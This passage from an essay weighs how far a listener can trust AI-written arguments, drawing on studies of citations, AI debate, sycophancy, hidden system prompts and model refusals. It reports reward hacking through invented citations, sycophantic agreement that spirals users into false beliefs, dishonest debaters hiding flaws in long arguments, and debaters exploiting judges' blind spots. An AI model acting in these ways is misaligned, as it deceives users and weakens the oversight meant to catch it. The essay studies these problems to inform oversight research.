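An AI system can make its claims easier to check by citing sources, and most systems that search the web now do. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. Of the 2,848 answers, 91% contained citations, with an average of nine each.

People rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by AI at the top of the results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, and many searches are too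 trivial to need checking. A person being argued into something may be more careful. But if the rate is anywhere near 1%, citations mostly make an argument look supported without the listener checking them.

Citations appear to increase trust in an answer even when they don't support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants read a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

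A random citation raises trust as much as a relevant one only if nobody looks at it. A source with an assigned side can supply nine references for either conclusion, so citations the listener hasn't opened add nothing to the case factor. They may even do harm if they make the listener feel that someone else has checked them.

Listeners who check citations will find that some lead nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so these had probably never existed. Systems that write long research reports invented addresses at more than twice the rate of those that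 run a single search. The worst of them also cited the most, averaging 113 addresses per question, so a longer reference list was not necessarily more reliable.

This fault is easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of broken addresses in the models' final answers fell below 1%. Confirming that an address works is a weak check, though, because the page may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI systems on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Almost every paper the systems cited existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim attached to them. An AI judged this from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in some papers. Even so, a listener who only confirmed that the papers existed would have missed most of the errors.

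Asking a model for sources can lead it to invent them if it has no good ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to openly available models. Some were raw text predictors, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in the assistants but not, on the whole, in the raw models. Across the first twelve models, the effect of asking was 48 percentage points larger in the assistants. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

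Naboulsi suspects that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. An automatic scorer that used only superficial features of citations, without checking that they existed, ranked the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. He concludes that this explanation is possible but unproven, since the assistants may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. A reader who is impressed by a long list of references but opens none of them is judging the answer in much the same way.

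These error rates show how far to trust a citation. How far a good citation should raise the listener's belief in the conclusion depends on how much more often citations fail when the conclusion is false, which none of these citation studies measured. Even if one in ten citations for false conclusions were invented and none for true ones, a working link would be only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false. The listener usually gains more from reading the linked page, which may contain both the evidence and the circumstances that the source left out.

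A listener who consults no sources can still check an argument against what she already knows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which language models argued for true or false positions. The models' advantage when arguing for the truth was only about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer beforehand, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not assign confidence levels. One likely explanation is that confident participants knew more and could immediately reject false claims, as people did in the quiz when they already knew some of the answers. The models also made concessions much more often when defending a false position, so raising specific objections may reveal something that a source's opening case did not.

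## An opponent arguing the other side

A listener who cannot check a case can look for someone to argue against it. The easiest way is to ask one language model for the best case on each side, in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. Karpathy did something similar and came away believing the case he had read last. He might have learned more by comparing how strong the two cases were, but only if the model argues better for true conclusions than for false ones.

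Suppose a listener rates each case for strength, and her rating is the source's skill, plus a bonus *b* if the conclusion is true, plus random noise with variance *s*². The bonus is the source's truth advantage in rating points. When one source writes both cases, its skill adds the same amount to each rating, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels it. Let *d* be the rating of the case for the claim minus the rating of the case against it. On average, *d* equals *b* if the claim is true and −*b* if it is false, and its variance is 2*s*² either way. If the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is:

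exp(−(*d* − *b*)² / 4*s*²) / exp(−(*d* + *b*)² / 4*s*²) = exp(*bd* / *s*²)

With *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a lead of one point has a ratio of exp(0.5), or 1.65, which moves the listener from 50% to 62%.

A listener learns much less from a single case, because its strength could come from a true conclusion or a skilled source. If skill varies between sources with a standard deviation of 2, the ratings have a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. A case that scores one point above the midpoint between the averages for true and false conclusions then has a likelihood ratio of exp(0.5/5), or 1.11. A one-point lead between two cases written by different sources also has a ratio of 1.11, because the difference in their skill adds to the noise. A second case therefore helps most when the two advocates are equally skilled, which she can arrange by using the same model for both.

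| Bonus *b* | Ratio of a one-point lead | How often the higher-rated case is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 64% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 76% |

If *b* is zero, the ratio is 1 however large the lead. Reading both cases may still keep the listener from being carried away by the first, but it gives her no evidence about which is right. An opponent helps her judge that only if the truth already has an advantage or the exchange itself gives it one.

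Asking one model for both cases also does not remove any advantage that one side of the question has. If cases for forgery usually score a point higher than cases for authenticity, whether or not the map is forged, then a one-point lead for forgery is not evidence of forgery, and the listener should subtract the usual lead before applying the formula. Often she won't know the usual lead. If it averages zero but varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio for a one-point lead falls from 1.65 to 1.18. The model may also argue better for its own opinion, as Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment suggested.

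### What a reply can add

An opponent who can reply might increase the bonus. In the example of the collapsed bridge, an opponent arguing against sabotage has a strong incentive to find out and mention that the inspector had already announced his retirement. If misleading cases contain more points that a reply can undermine in this way than sound cases do, replies favour the truth. If they raise *b* from 0.5 to 1, the ratio of a one-point lead rises from 1.65 to 2.72. But an opponent on the false side can also reply, and might invent a retirement. The exchange then favours the truth only if the listener looks up the disputed fact.

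Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition of this kind brings out the truth for a decision-maker who receives verifiable information from people with a stake in her decision. If she reasons well about their motives and knows enough about the subject, she may not need competition, because she can draw out everything from a single party, as the sceptical buyers of apples did. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove her need for such reasoning and knowledge.

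In the diamond auction, for example, each box has ten signs. If one advocate shows every favourable sign and an opponent shows every unfavourable one, the listener sees all ten and can take them at face value, without guessing how either advocate chose. If each may show at most three, both have three to show in 82% of cases. This is equally common for boxes with diamonds and empty boxes, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The opponent has then stopped a naive listener from putting the probability of a diamond at 77%, as she would have after seeing only the three favourable signs, but has not told her anything about the box. She learns something only when one side has fewer than three signs to show. If that side is the opponent, the probability of a diamond rises from 50% to 93%. Two short AI answers that argue opposite sides with three reasons each will usually be like the case where both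 advocates show three signs, and tell the reader nothing about which side is right.

Competition can even reduce what the listener learns. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies whose products each have a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works or say nothing.

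Suppose two drug companies each choose whether to reveal results about their own drug. Each sells to 25% of customers if neither reveals its results, and to 34% if both do. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each could also publish results about the other's drug, it would want to, and customers could learn everything. An opponent is therefore more useful when he can reveal what the other side would rather hide than when he can only promote his own answer.

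Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages. An AI system that makes 37 factual claims in one conversation might well be able to. In a debate between AI systems, length limits can help the judge keep up, but they also bring back the problem of three signs against three.

### Refuting a lie

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every step of a false argument, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one faulty step.

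*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large software change, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which uses a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library. A human judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

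This procedure works much better than random checks, because an opponent who knows where the fault is can show it to the judge. The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems by watching such a debate than she could alone. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the fault.

Several researchers have proposed ways to measure whether a debate design gives the truth an advantage in practice. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest judging a design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) instead measures how much better an AI system scores for telling the truth than for deceiving, a quantity close to the bonus *b*.

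### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, and found that the honest debater often could not find the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. *Debate update* calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The dishonest debater makes the argument so long that both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

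They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number X of suitable size. He claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but she cannot tell which without finding a factor. She can only tell the judge that the argument contains an error somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof that the number is not prime.

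Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the judge might learn that factoring is hard and that checking a proof is not. They give a more general method, in which the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. Eventually he is either defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions, from which he can easily derive a false answer. He doesn't have to know which assumptions are false, so an opponent with the same knowledge may not know either.

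If a long argument has only one fault, random checks are unlikely to find it, and the judge can't distrust all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. The honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for two physics questions had around 30 claims each before they were half finished. When the debaters disagreed about a claim at the end of a branch, their probabilities for it differed by at most about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly, and few people can judge probabilities that finely.

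Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a different procedure, *prover-estimator debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign each claim a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

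In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. To win, the prover would have to show that one of those figures was too high or too low, which would require knowing something about the factors. The estimator no longer has to find the false step, and not knowing where it is now puts the prover at a disadvantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If an argument needs fifty independent steps to all be true, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the argument has a 95% chance of holding. At 98% per step, that chance falls to 36%. If the prover cannot show that 98%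 is too low, it loses even when every step is correct.

The procedure therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones, which seems reasonable for a judge who cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart. An ordinary listener can do the same by treating a long argument as unproved when neither side can say where it might fail. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way the paper defined stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

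### Debates before human judges

The largest recent experiment with human judges gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. One pair was about whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

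Most participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants had a consultancy session with one copy, which defended a randomly assigned statement. Afterwards they chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

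An accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 57.6/42.4, or about 1.36. An onlooker who knew only which statement a judge chose after the debate could multiply the odds of that statement by 1.36, which would raise its probability from, say, 20% to 25%. This assumes that the judges were equally accurate whichever statement was true, and that the new question and judge resemble those in the experiment. The ratio describes the judge's final verdict, which combines the debate with whatever she already believed. After consultancy, the same calculation gives 0.95, so a verdict provided essentially no evidence.

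The ratio of 1.36 is quite uncertain. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 47% to 67% for the final accuracy and 0.9 to 2.0 for the ratio. The main debate group's initial accuracy was also unusually low. The other four groups were right 50% to 52% of the time beforehand, about what guessing would give, so part of the 16-point rise may be a return to chance level after an unlucky start.

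The other groups that read debates make a modest benefit more credible. In one, participants answered a different question on the same topic afterwards, and 58.4% were right. In two more, 63.0% and 54.3% were right just before they discussed the debate with other people or with AI systems. Together, the four groups did clearly better than chance, although the improvement was statistically reliable only in the main one. The discussions themselves added almost nothing. Combining separate votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

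People's confidence after a debate was also a useful sign of whether they were right. Among people in the main debate and human discussion groups, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, a ratio of about 2.8 right answers to each wrong one. Consultancy increased people's confidence without making them more accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern on a subject where people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 scientific claims over 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Both formats used GPT-4o, which could cite published sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Under the same assumptions as before, verdicts had a likelihood ratio of 2.3 after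 debate and 1.5 after consultancy.

In the consultancy sessions, which had no opponent, people often accepted false answers. A consultant arguing for the truth changed the mind of someone who had started with the wrong answer 75% of the time, while one arguing for a falsehood changed the mind of someone who had started with the right answer 51% of the time. Over all the sessions, people ended up agreeing with a correct consultant 84% of the time and an incorrect one 63% of the time, a ratio of 1.3.

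Debate mainly helped people keep their correct answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so the results for people may not extend beyond COVID-19.

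### Debates before AI judges

Language models now do much of the judging of other models, and earlier experiments suggested that debate helps them when they lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Debate helped both human and AI judges answer questions about the story, although the humans did better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer without help.

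Carro and colleagues also got mixed results when they replaced their human judges with AI systems. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers think that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them only a little, and a good argument for the false side could still persuade them.

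In another test, the researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief about a topic and others from a false one. After reading a debate, both groups moved further towards what they already believed, so the first group became slightly more accurate and the second slightly less. When three copies then discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Carro and colleagues point out that the first result could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

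A second 2026 experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), helps explain when an opponent is useful to an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, by about 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no difference for the other two pairs.

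Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work much less often after hearing the critic. With only five pairs, this explanation is promising but not established. Both conditions make sense in terms of the bonus *b*, because an opponent who knows no more than the judge can't help her find the truth, and an objection she doesn't check is only another assertion.

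The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposed solution, so its decision to object was itself evidence, just as a dealer's choice of side is when nobody has assigned it. A critic assigned to object would have objected whether the solution was right or wrong. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

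Rebuttals may matter more for a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train models on mathematics, with an AI judge awarding the scores. In this kind of training, convincing the judge is often easier than solving the problem, so a model's score can rise while its answers do not improve. Adding an opponent reduced this problem. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, its verdicts were most reliable if the first debater could answer the opponent, less reliable if the opponent had the last word, and least reliable with no opponent. In preliminary tests with a stronger judge, letting the first debater reply made no difference.

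A judge may also make the same mistake repeatedly, and a debater who learns of it can exploit it whether or not he is right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a 2026 paper, cited by Carro and colleagues, that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Adding judges is not enough if they are copies of one model, because they share its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they increased their AI panels from three judges to seven.

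### When the truth is harder to support

Sometimes the true answer is harder to argue for, perhaps because the best evidence has disappeared or is too technical for the listener. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies this possibility with a listener who ignores how debaters select their evidence. The debaters are AI systems that know the right answer, and each presents one piece of evidence per round. Each piece multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by exp(1), or about 2.7, if that answer is false, and by exp(1 + λ) if it is true. λ, which can be negative, measures how much easier the truth is to support, so it plays much the same role as *b*.

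With one debater on each side, the two pieces of evidence in a round nearly cancel, and each round multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the listener initially gives the true answer a 20% probability. After 14 rounds she thinks it slightly more likely than not, and after 50 she gives it 97%. If λ is instead −0.1 and she starts at 80%, she slightly favours the false answer after 14 rounds and gives the true one less than 3% after 50. A long debate makes her more certain in both cases, and she can't tell from her experience which case she is in.

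Sornwanee also considers a case with two possible answers, where the AI systems choose sides one after another. Each system mainly wants the listener to choose its answer and has only a slight preference about whether she chooses correctly. If λ is small, the answer with more supporters wins, so every system tries to join the winning side and they all give the same answer. With an even number of systems, a tie is possible, and the answer that is easier to support would win it. With an odd number, ties can't happen, and the systems' slight preference determines the answer instead.

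He proves two results for when those influences conflict. If the truth is easier to support but the systems would slightly prefer the listener to be wrong, an even number of them all tell the truth and an odd number all lie. If the truth is harder to support but they would slightly prefer her to be right, the pattern reverses. Both results assume systems that know the answer and anticipate one another perfectly, so they are a poor guide to how many chatbots to consult today. But they show that unanimous agreement among AI systems can be worthless as evidence, because each may have joined the others only to be on the winning side.

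## Who chose the side, what the source refuses to argue, and its track record

Checking claims and hearing an opponent help a listener judge the case itself. The side factor measures what she can learn from the side the source took, which is nothing if a prompt or a coin flip decided it. Often, though, nobody has told the model which side to argue, and its choice may depend on the truth, on what the listener said she believed, or on an instruction she can't see.

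### When the model follows the listener

People often tell a chatbot what they think before they ask it a question. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion *sycophancy*. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of users' opinions that are right and 75% of those that are wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/75, or 1.27, so a user who was 70% confident in her opinion should move to only 75%. Its disagreement has a ratio of 5/25, or 0.2, and should move her much further, down to 32%.

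*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models revise their answers in response to what users say they believe, even when those beliefs contradict the answer the models would otherwise give. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate the effect of evidence from that of flattery by comparing the probability a model assigns to a claim when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party believes it, and when the user believes it. The change between the first two cases shows how much weight the model gives to someone else's opinion. Any further change when the opinion is the user's looks more like flattery.

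Even a perfectly reasonable model may agree with a user partly because it treated her opinion as evidence. If she then takes its agreement as independent support, she counts her own opinion twice.

Repeated agreement can make a user very confident. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a conversation in which the user states a view in each round, and the chatbot gives whichever reply, true or false, most raises her confidence in it. Suppose she starts at 50%, states each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and treats each reply as three times as likely if the view she stated is true as if it is false. After the first reply, she is 75% confident in the view she stated, and three more rounds on the same side raise that to 90%, 96% and 99%. The chance that her next three remarks all match the first is about 65%. Her arithmetic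 is correct throughout, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot can produce a similar effect without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of a fair sample. A user who suspects that left-handers make better tennis players might hear about Rafael Nadal and Martina Navratilova. Each name raises her confidence, even though she would have heard the same names if left-handers had no advantage.

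She can avoid much of this by asking the question without giving her opinion. She can also claim the opposite opinion in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. If the answer to a factual question stays the same, that doesn't show that the model is honest about everything else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found no consistent evidence that a single mechanism causes models to agree with factual errors, overpraise users' work and endorse users' moral views.

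### Neutral questions and hidden instructions

When the user asks neutrally and the model answers honestly, the side factor depends on how accurate the model is on that kind of question. A model might be right on 99% of settled questions and 60% of disputed ones. For a disputed question, the factor would then be 60/40, or 1.5, if the model is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false.

Someone other than the user may also be giving the model instructions. An *operator*, such as a company that builds a product on someone else's model, can write a *system prompt*, which the model reads before the conversation starts and the user usually never sees. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out how Claude should handle politics in Anthropic's own products. A footnote adds that customers who build on Claude need not follow these standards and can configure it to reflect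 their own values, as long as they obey Anthropic's usage policy.

Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot advises a customer to buy extra cover. Without instructions, the underlying model would give the right advice 80% of the time, whether or not the customer needed the cover, so its side factor would be 4. The customer thinks there is a 25% chance that the insurer has told it to recommend the cover to everyone. Allowing for that chance, the chatbot would recommend the cover to 85% of the customers who need it (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8) and 40% of those who don't (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), so the side factor falls from 4 to 2.1. A 10% suspicion would reduce it to 2.9, and certainty would reduce it to 1.

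Advice *against* the cover goes against the operator's interests, and only a chatbot without the instruction would give it. The customer can therefore trust it about as much as advice from the model without instructions.

If the insurer published the system prompt, the customer would know whether the factor was 4 or 1. She could follow the advice if it was 4 and look elsewhere if it was 1. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude.ai service. But users have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and a developer can also favour a side through training, which leaves no short text to publish.

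### What a model refuses to argue

Even when someone else assigns the side, the side factor can exceed 1 if the model refuses to argue for some false conclusions. Costello and colleagues recorded how often each model in their conspiracy experiments argued for its assigned side. An automated evaluator judged this from the model's first substantial reply. In earlier tests, such judgements had agreed with human coders' 84% of the time.

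The table below again treats arguing against a theory as arguing for the truth. It assumes the last four models always argued against a theory when told to, which gives the highest possible side factor.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Argued against it when told to | Side factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 98% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 99% | 1.02 |
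| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85.2% | 99.5% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | Assumed 100% | At most 1.03 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | Assumed 100% | At most 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Assumed 100% | At most 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | Assumed 100% | At most 4.7 |

For most of these models, the willingness to argue a side is almost no evidence for that side. Multiplying the odds by 1.17 takes a listener from 50% to 54%. GPT-5.2 is the exception, with a factor of 4.7 that would take the same listener to 82%. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in 15.6%. On average, people who had these conversations ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

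A source's refusal to argue a side is stronger evidence than its compliance. The truthful version of GPT-4o failed to argue for 14.8% of the theories and against only 0.5%, so failure was about 30 times as common when the assigned side was false. That ratio is unreliable because 0.5% of that group is only about two conversations.

Models sometimes concede after they start defending a side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. A concession was more than 100 times as likely when the answer was false. But nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. A newer model, GPT-5, never conceded in 702 conversations, so a listener may learn nothing by waiting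 for a current model to concede.

Someone who receives an AI-written argument from another person doesn't see any refusals that came before it. If GPT-5.2 won't write a case for a conspiracy theory, the sender can ask Claude Opus 4.6 instead. The side factor of a forwarded argument is therefore close to 1, whichever model wrote it.

Refusals also depend on what the developer has trained the model to treat as false. Suppose a developer classifies 90% of claims correctly, and its model argues for every claim the developer considers true and 21.4% of those it considers false. The side factor is then 3.1 instead of 4.7. A refusal has a ratio of 1/9. Training the model to refuse more of the claims the developer considers false would not make a refusal stronger evidence, because a refusal can't be more reliable than the developer's judgement. In the summer of 1972, a model that refused to contradict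 official statements would have refused to argue that people close to President Nixon were involved in the Watergate burglary. Costello and colleagues' experiments included very few real conspiracies, so they can't show whether GPT-5.2 would also refuse to argue for those.

### Arguing both sides of politics equally well

Developers often try to stop their models from favouring a side on contested political questions. Anthropic's policy is that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions and should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The company argues that a model that was more persuasive for one side, or refused to engage with some arguments, would not respect users' independence. Anthropic also faced political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that it was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

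To test the policy, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political positions, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. No model refused more than 9% of the requests. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that OpenAI's own tests had found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

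If a model defended both sides of every question equally well, its cases for true conclusions would be as good as its cases for false ones, and the case factor would be 1. If it also argued whichever side the user requested and never refused, the side factor would be 1 too. Such a model would meet the condition of the thesis by design, so a case it wrote on request should change the listener's mind only through facts she could check.

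High scores don't show that current models are quite like this, because Anthropic's grader compared how thorough the replies looked, and equally thorough replies may not be equally persuasive. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 as the grader sometimes passed pairs in which one reply seemed helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

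Each test also covered only a single reply, and a model may drift towards the user's politics in a longer conversation. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested newer ones in simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages designed to push them away from neutrality. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. These are the company's own figures, and a panel of AI models did the judging, so they are weak evidence of how the models rank. But they suggest that a model can be even-handed in one reply and still move towards the user's politics later in the conversation.

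An even-handed model gives the listener one less clue about which side is right, but that clue could be no better than the developer's judgement. If a model argued better for whatever its developer believed about immigration or taxes, its users would learn what the developer believed, and any mistake would reach all of them at once. Even-handedness still leaves some decisions to the developer. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide which questions lack consensus. If a model will write a case for rent control but not for a faked moon landing, the listener learns that its developer probably considers only the first question open.

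### Learning from a track record

A listener who doesn't know how a source chooses its side can look at how often it has been right. Suppose she starts by assuming that every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the source has then answered *k* of *n* questions correctly, the probability that its next answer is right is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Four right answers out of four give a probability of 5/6, which is a side factor of 5. Twenty out of twenty give a factor of 21, and a single mistake among the twenty lowers it to 10.

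If the source was right on two of four earlier questions, the factor is 1. If it was wrong on all four, the factor is 1/5, so on a question with two possible answers she should lean towards the one the source rejects. This assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones and that the source chooses its side in the same way.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by the psychologist Cameron Jones and colleagues, tested whether people learn from such records. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Most then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the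 fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how often people accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
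| 3, AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was right about half the time. The third ended with a question she had been confident and right about, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer.

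People relied less on AI advisers that had been wrong when they got feedback. Without feedback, the advisers' record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Reliance on the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, before it had any track record.

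The third experiment also gave some participants a one-line hint that stated the AI's answer without an argument. Among those who received feedback, 25% accepted the final hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if the earlier hints had been wrong. The effect of the track record did not differ significantly from its effect in conversations. We would expect this if people use a track record to judge the side the source takes, since a hint contains no argument.

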